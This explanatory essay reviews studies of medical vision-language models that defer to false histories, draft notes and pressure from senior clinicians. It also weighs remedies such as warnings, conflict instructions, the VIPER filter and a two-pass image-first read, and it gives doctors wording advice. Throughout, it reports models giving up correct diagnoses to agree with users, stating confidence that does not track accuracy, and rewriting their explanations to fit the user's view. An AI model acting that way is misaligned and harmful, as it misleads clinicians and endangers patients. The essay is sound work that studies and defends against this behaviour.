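Suppose a doctor is 50% sure of a pneumothorax and consults a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the model never defers to the doctor, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the doctor's estimate to 80%. If it defers in half of the cases where it would otherwise disagree, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate should rise only to 60%. If it always defers, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 50%. A doctor who assumes the model never defers, when it defers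 half the time, will be 80% sure when the evidence supports only 60%.

In this calculation, if the model defers equally often whether or not the disease is present, a "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 however large *s* is, and should lower the estimate to 20%. A deferential model disagrees less often, but a doctor should take its disagreement as seriously as an independent reader's.

A rate of one half is plausible. When the prompt cited a radiologist's wrong diagnosis, the models that Geduk and colleagues tested replaced 28% to 52% of their correct diagnoses with it. They also adopted it in 37% to 66% of the cases they had got wrong by themselves. In many of those cases, the model's own answer would have differed from the radiologist's and might have prompted another look.

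A reader could not detect the problem from a model's stated confidence. When the prompt included the false specialist opinion, the five models gave an average confidence of 77% but were right 35.5% of the time, and their confidence was no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

A second radiologist who knows the first one's opinion is not independent either, and can repeat the first one's mistake. Geduk and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. When a model repeats a doctor's own mistake, the doctor may therefore give it as much weight as a colleague's view. The agreed finding then goes into the report and becomes the starting point for the next reader, or for the next model that takes that report as input.

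## What makes a read harder to lead

Giving a model only the image and a neutral question keeps a false history from misleading it, but also withholds a true history that could help. A good remedy therefore has to protect correct reads from false text and still let true text correct wrong reads. These goals can conflict. In the text experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also much harder to correct. Researchers have tested most remedies only on false suggestions, and a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score on such a test.

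### Warnings and worked examples

Dietrich and colleagues tried two additions to their biased prompts. In the bias audit, they told the model to look for potentially misleading cues and disregard them before choosing an answer. In the one-shot method, they showed the model one biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer and asked it to avoid the same error on the next question.

RSNA reports that the audit raised scores by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on image questions. The worked example raised them by 4.0 and 24.9 points. The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated by adding these gains to the average score under the three biased prompts.

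| Questions | Neutral prompt | Biased prompts | With bias audit | With worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 84.8% | 72.9% | 78.5% | 76.9% |
| With image | 59.5% | 16.5% | 32.3% | 41.4% |

On image questions, the audit recovered just over a third of the lost accuracy and the worked example just under three-fifths. The example may work better there because it shows the model what a misleading cue looks like, whereas the audit relies on the model to recognise one.

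Neither gain proves that the models re-examined the image. Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out the option favoured by the cue and guessed among the other three would score 33%, about what the models scored with the audit. On a ward, where the doctor's suggestion is often right, this strategy would make the model reject correct diagnoses. Dietrich's biased prompts were all misleading, so the experiment could not detect this problem.

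Yuan and colleagues tested similar additions on the 24 models in EchoBench. The first was a warning to rely on the image and medical knowledge and never to accept a user's claim without checking it against them. A second version replaced the warning with an example of a mistake, in which the user says several colleagues agree on a wrong diagnosis and the model accepts it. A third version added an example of a good answer, in which the model rejects a diagnosis the user got from a friend.

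The table gives the share of answers that matched the user's wrong option.

| Model | No remedy | Warning | Example of a mistake | Both examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.4% | 39.9% | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Grok-2-Vision | 90.0% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| MedDr (medical) | 58.5% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
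| LLaVA-Med V1.5 (medical) | 98.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.1% |

The warning alone produced most of the improvement in the commercial models, and two examples did only slightly better. LLaVA-Med hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues attribute its poor results to a failure to follow instructions, which may also explain why the warning had little effect.

GPT-4.1 answered 33.7% of the neutral questions wrongly, and with both examples it matched the user's wrong option at the same rate. The examples could have removed nearly all of the user's influence, if the model would have made the remaining errors anyway, or they could have removed much less. Yuan and colleagues do not report accuracy under the biased prompts, so a model that swapped the user's wrong option for another wrong option would count as improved. They state that the remedies did not lower accuracy on neutral questions but give no figures.

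The researchers also did not test the remedies on users who were right. They did challenge each commercial model's wrong answers in three rounds, but with no remedy applied. The user first asked the model to think again, then said that the answer was completely wrong, and finally supplied the correct option. By the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash had corrected 98.9% of its errors, and GPT-4.1 only 50.3%. When the user supplied the correct option, GPT-4.1 adopted it for about one in eight of its remaining errors. A warning against accepting users' claims could make such a model even harder to correct.

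### An instruction for conflicts

A prompt can also state which source should take precedence. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with GPT-5.5. They took the 73 films the model had read correctly without context and added a false earlier report or a false draft note. They repeated the test with three system instructions and changed nothing else. The table gives the number of correct reads lost.

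| Instruction | False earlier report | False draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly (the benchmark's usual instruction) | 40 of 73 (54.8%) | 56 of 73 (76.7%) |
| The current image is the primary evidence | 42 of 73 (57.5%) | 55 of 73 (75.3%) |
| Prefer the image when the context disagrees with it | 27 of 73 (37.0%) | 30 of 73 (41.1%) |

Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence changed the totals by only one or two reads, well within the model's ordinary variation. When Lee and colleagues reran the usual instruction, 5 answers with the earlier report and 8 with the draft note differed from the original run. Restrepo and colleagues got a similar result when they told models to prioritise the image over the report.

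Instructing the model to prefer the image when it conflicted with the note kept the false draft note from changing 26 reads (95% confidence interval for the reduction, about 25 to 47 percentage points). This instruction may have worked better because it specifies what to do when the sources disagree. The model still gave up two in five of its correct reads.

Lee and colleagues did not rerun the true reports and notes, so they could not measure what the instruction costs. A rough calculation suggests that the cost could be large. With the usual instruction, a true draft note raised GPT-5.5's correct reads from 73 to 170 of 240, a net gain of 97. The conflict instruction cut switching after a false note by 46% (26 of 56). If it also blocked 46% of the gain from true notes, it would cost about 45 correct reads. When a share *p* of the notes is right, the instruction would help overall only if

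26 × (1 − *p*) > 45 × *p*

which means that fewer than about 37% of the notes are right. A hospital with notes that unreliable might do as well to leave them out. The true cost may be much smaller, and a model that reads films better than GPT-5.5 would lose less by preferring them. But a developer who adds this instruction after testing it only on false notes could make the product worse.

An instruction's effect on one model also doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. When Ahmed and colleagues added a sentence to their system prompt saying that the documents were synthetic, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned fewer answers, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned more under some scripts.

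### Filtering out the pressure

Instead of warning the model about pressure, VIPER, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, has the model remove it. Both steps take place within a single prompt:

1. The model restates the case, keeping what bears on the image and the question and dropping appeals to rank, consensus or emotion.
2. The model answers from the restatement and the image, in a fixed format that puts the evidence first.

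If a user writes, "I am the attending, the family is desperate, and this is a pneumothorax," the first step should leave only the film and the question of whether it shows a pneumothorax.

Guo and colleagues tested VIPER on answers that 16 models had abandoned under pressure. With VIPER, the models kept an average of 40.6% of those answers. When asked to reason step by step, they kept 24.5%, fewer than when told to act as a confident expert. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model already influenced by the user will use its reasoning to justify the user's view.

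The results are inconsistent. The summary gives 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but the detailed breakdown gives 18.8%. The breakdown averages about 33% across all 16 models. The samples also seem small, since every GPT-4o percentage in the breakdown is a multiple of 1/35.

VIPER's success depended on the kind of message:

| Message after the correct answer | Abandoned answers that VIPER saved |
|---|---|
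| An error could harm the patient or waste resources | 55.0% |
| The image may be of poor quality | 44.8% |
| The family is anxious | 39.2% |
| Other experts agree on a different option | 28.9% |
| A senior consultant has advised a change | 26.9% |
| A senior expert warns of a serious error | 20.3% |
| One particular wrong option deserves another look | 17.7% |

The method did worst against a senior expert's correction and a named rival diagnosis, the two challenges a mistaken doctor is most likely to make. Claude 3 Opus kept none of its answers when corrected by the expert and 1.8% when given the rival diagnosis. GPT-4o kept 45.7% and 77.1%, respectively. Guo and colleagues conclude that a disguised suggestion can corrupt the first step, so that the model leaves out image features that contradict the user.

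They also propose attention to socially loaded words as a mechanism. Under pressure, average attention on those words rose from 0.045 to 0.076, and VIPER reduced it to 0.052. But step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.054 and saved the fewest answers, so lower attention on those words explains little of VIPER's advantage.

The test counts only answers that the models had already abandoned, so it cannot show whether VIPER makes a model abandon answers it would otherwise have kept. Every message pushed the model away from a correct answer, so the test could not show what happens when the consultant is right. If a consultant says, "The patient was lying flat, so look for air at the base of the lung," a good filter would remove the speaker's rank and keep the sentence. Guo and colleagues did not test whether models make that distinction. Nor did they test false histories, such as a false report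 of chest pain, which contain no social pressure for a filter to remove.

### The two-pass read

Dietrich doubts that any single defence will work everywhere. The commentator Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh calls for several layers of defence, including stress tests with misleading prompts, safeguards in the prompt, signals of uncertainty, and checks against outside sources through retrieval or other tools. But Idoko and colleagues showed that retrieval can bring in another patient's findings.

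Warnings, conflict instructions and filters all leave the misleading text in the prompt and rely on the model to handle it. A hospital can instead control when the text arrives, by having the model read each image twice:

1. Give the model the image and a neutral question in a new conversation, and save the answer. This is the image-only read.
2. In a separate conversation, give it the same image and question together with the history.
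3. Compare the answers. If they differ, ask the model for the reason and record it.
4. Show the radiologist both reads and the reason.

The radiologist's next step depends on the reason for the change from the image-only read. If the reason is a feature that the image-only read left out, such as a faint line near the top of the lung, the radiologist can look for it. If the reason is only the history, a different diagnosis may be justified, but the recorded findings should stay the same.

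A false history cannot influence the image-only read because the model has not received one. VIPER cannot rule out this influence, since the model has already processed the user's message when it starts to filter. The second pass needs its own conversation because a history that arrives after an answer may act like pushback. The text models that Ping and colleagues tested accepted false claims more often when the claims came after their answer than when they came with the question.

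Griscom (2002), in *A Suggestion: Look at the Images First, Before You Read the History*, proposed this order for human readers. Babcook's experiment supports the idea, because a read made before the suggestive history was given would have shown which signs of disease the history added.

Berbaum's experiment on children's films is the main evidence against reading a film before seeing the history, because readers clearly gained from the history only when they had it before they looked. A radiologist who reads first should therefore search the film again once the history arrives, not just reconsider the conclusion. Writing down a first impression could also strengthen anchoring, since the reader then has a recorded opinion to defend.

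Neither objection clearly applies to a model. On the second pass, the model processes the whole image again with the history present, so the history can affect how it reads every part. If the second pass runs in a separate conversation, the model does not see its first answer, so that answer cannot bias it.

No published experiment appears to have tested the full procedure on medical images, but MC-CXR contains the two reads it needs, one from the image alone and one with draft notes. With false notes, the comparison would flag all 56 cases that GPT-5.5 read correctly from the image alone and then got wrong. With true notes, it would also flag at least 97 corrections. The procedure helps only if the radiologist can tell the two kinds of change apart by looking at the image, because always keeping the image-only read would lose the corrections and always accepting the second read would keep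 the errors.

The model's stated reason may not help much, since the model that Felizzi and colleagues tested changed its account of a heart tracing to fit the user's diagnosis. The reason is best used to find a place on the image that a person can check.

The two-pass read also cannot correct a poor first read. GPT-5.5 misread 167 of the 240 films by itself, and saving the first read preserves those errors. Everett and colleagues ran the closest test of the order, using written cases without images. The model's diagnoses overlapped far less with the physician's when the model went first. Going first seems to make a model's opinion more independent, although that does not make it more accurate.

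### Wording for users

A doctor who types the question can apply some of this without changing the software. The table separates advice that researchers have tested on models from advice inferred from their results.

| Advice | Possible wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally first | "Describe this film." | Tested on CT and MRI, where misleading wording made Hulu-Med-14B much less accurate. |
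| Withhold your opinion until the model has answered | Afterwards: "I suspected a pneumothorax. Which features of the film support or contradict that?" | Experiments show that an opinion in the question lowers accuracy. Nobody has tested the follow-up wording. |
| Give symptoms, not a suspected diagnosis | "Sudden chest pain since this morning." | Untested as advice. |
| Allow the model to reject the question | "If I have assumed something the film does not show, tell me." | Untested in this form. Most models in MedVH rarely chose an option that rejected a false premise. |
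| Say what to do in a conflict | "If the notes and the film disagree, prefer the film and tell me." | The preference for the film reduced switching in GPT-5.5, tested with false notes only. The request to report the conflict is untested. |
| Do not ask "Are you sure?" | Repeat the neutral question in a new conversation. | Many EchoBench models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Repetition is untested as advice. |

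Hulu-Med-14B named lesions correctly more often with helpful wording than with neutral wording, so a doctor who asks only "Describe this film" may miss something that a pointed question would bring out. After the neutral answer, the doctor can ask, "Is there a pneumothorax?" and then ask the same about a finding that is clearly absent. If both answers are "yes", the first is weak evidence of a pneumothorax.

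Marking the suspicious area on the image does not reliably make a read harder to lead. Models in EchoBench generally agreed with the user less often when an outline or a shaded shape marked the lesion than when a box did, but those were different images, which may have been easier. In MC-CXR, many of the models' correct reads became wrong even when an arrow pointed to the real abnormality.

Permission to abstain is also weak protection, since the model that Felizzi and colleagues tested rarely used it even when the picture was blank.

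A doctor who has mentioned a diagnosis cannot take it back in the same conversation, because the words remain in the model's input. The simplest way to get an uninfluenced answer is to start a new conversation with the film and a neutral question. Any agreement that came after the diagnosis was mentioned deserves little weight, but a disagreement is still worth taking seriously. This advice follows from the measured rates of deference, but researchers have not yet tested whether it reduces doctors' mistakes.

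If software attaches an old report or a draft note that the doctor never sees, even a neutrally worded question can get an answer copied from that text. A hospital can reduce this risk by displaying the attached text beside the answer and letting the doctor rerun the question without it.
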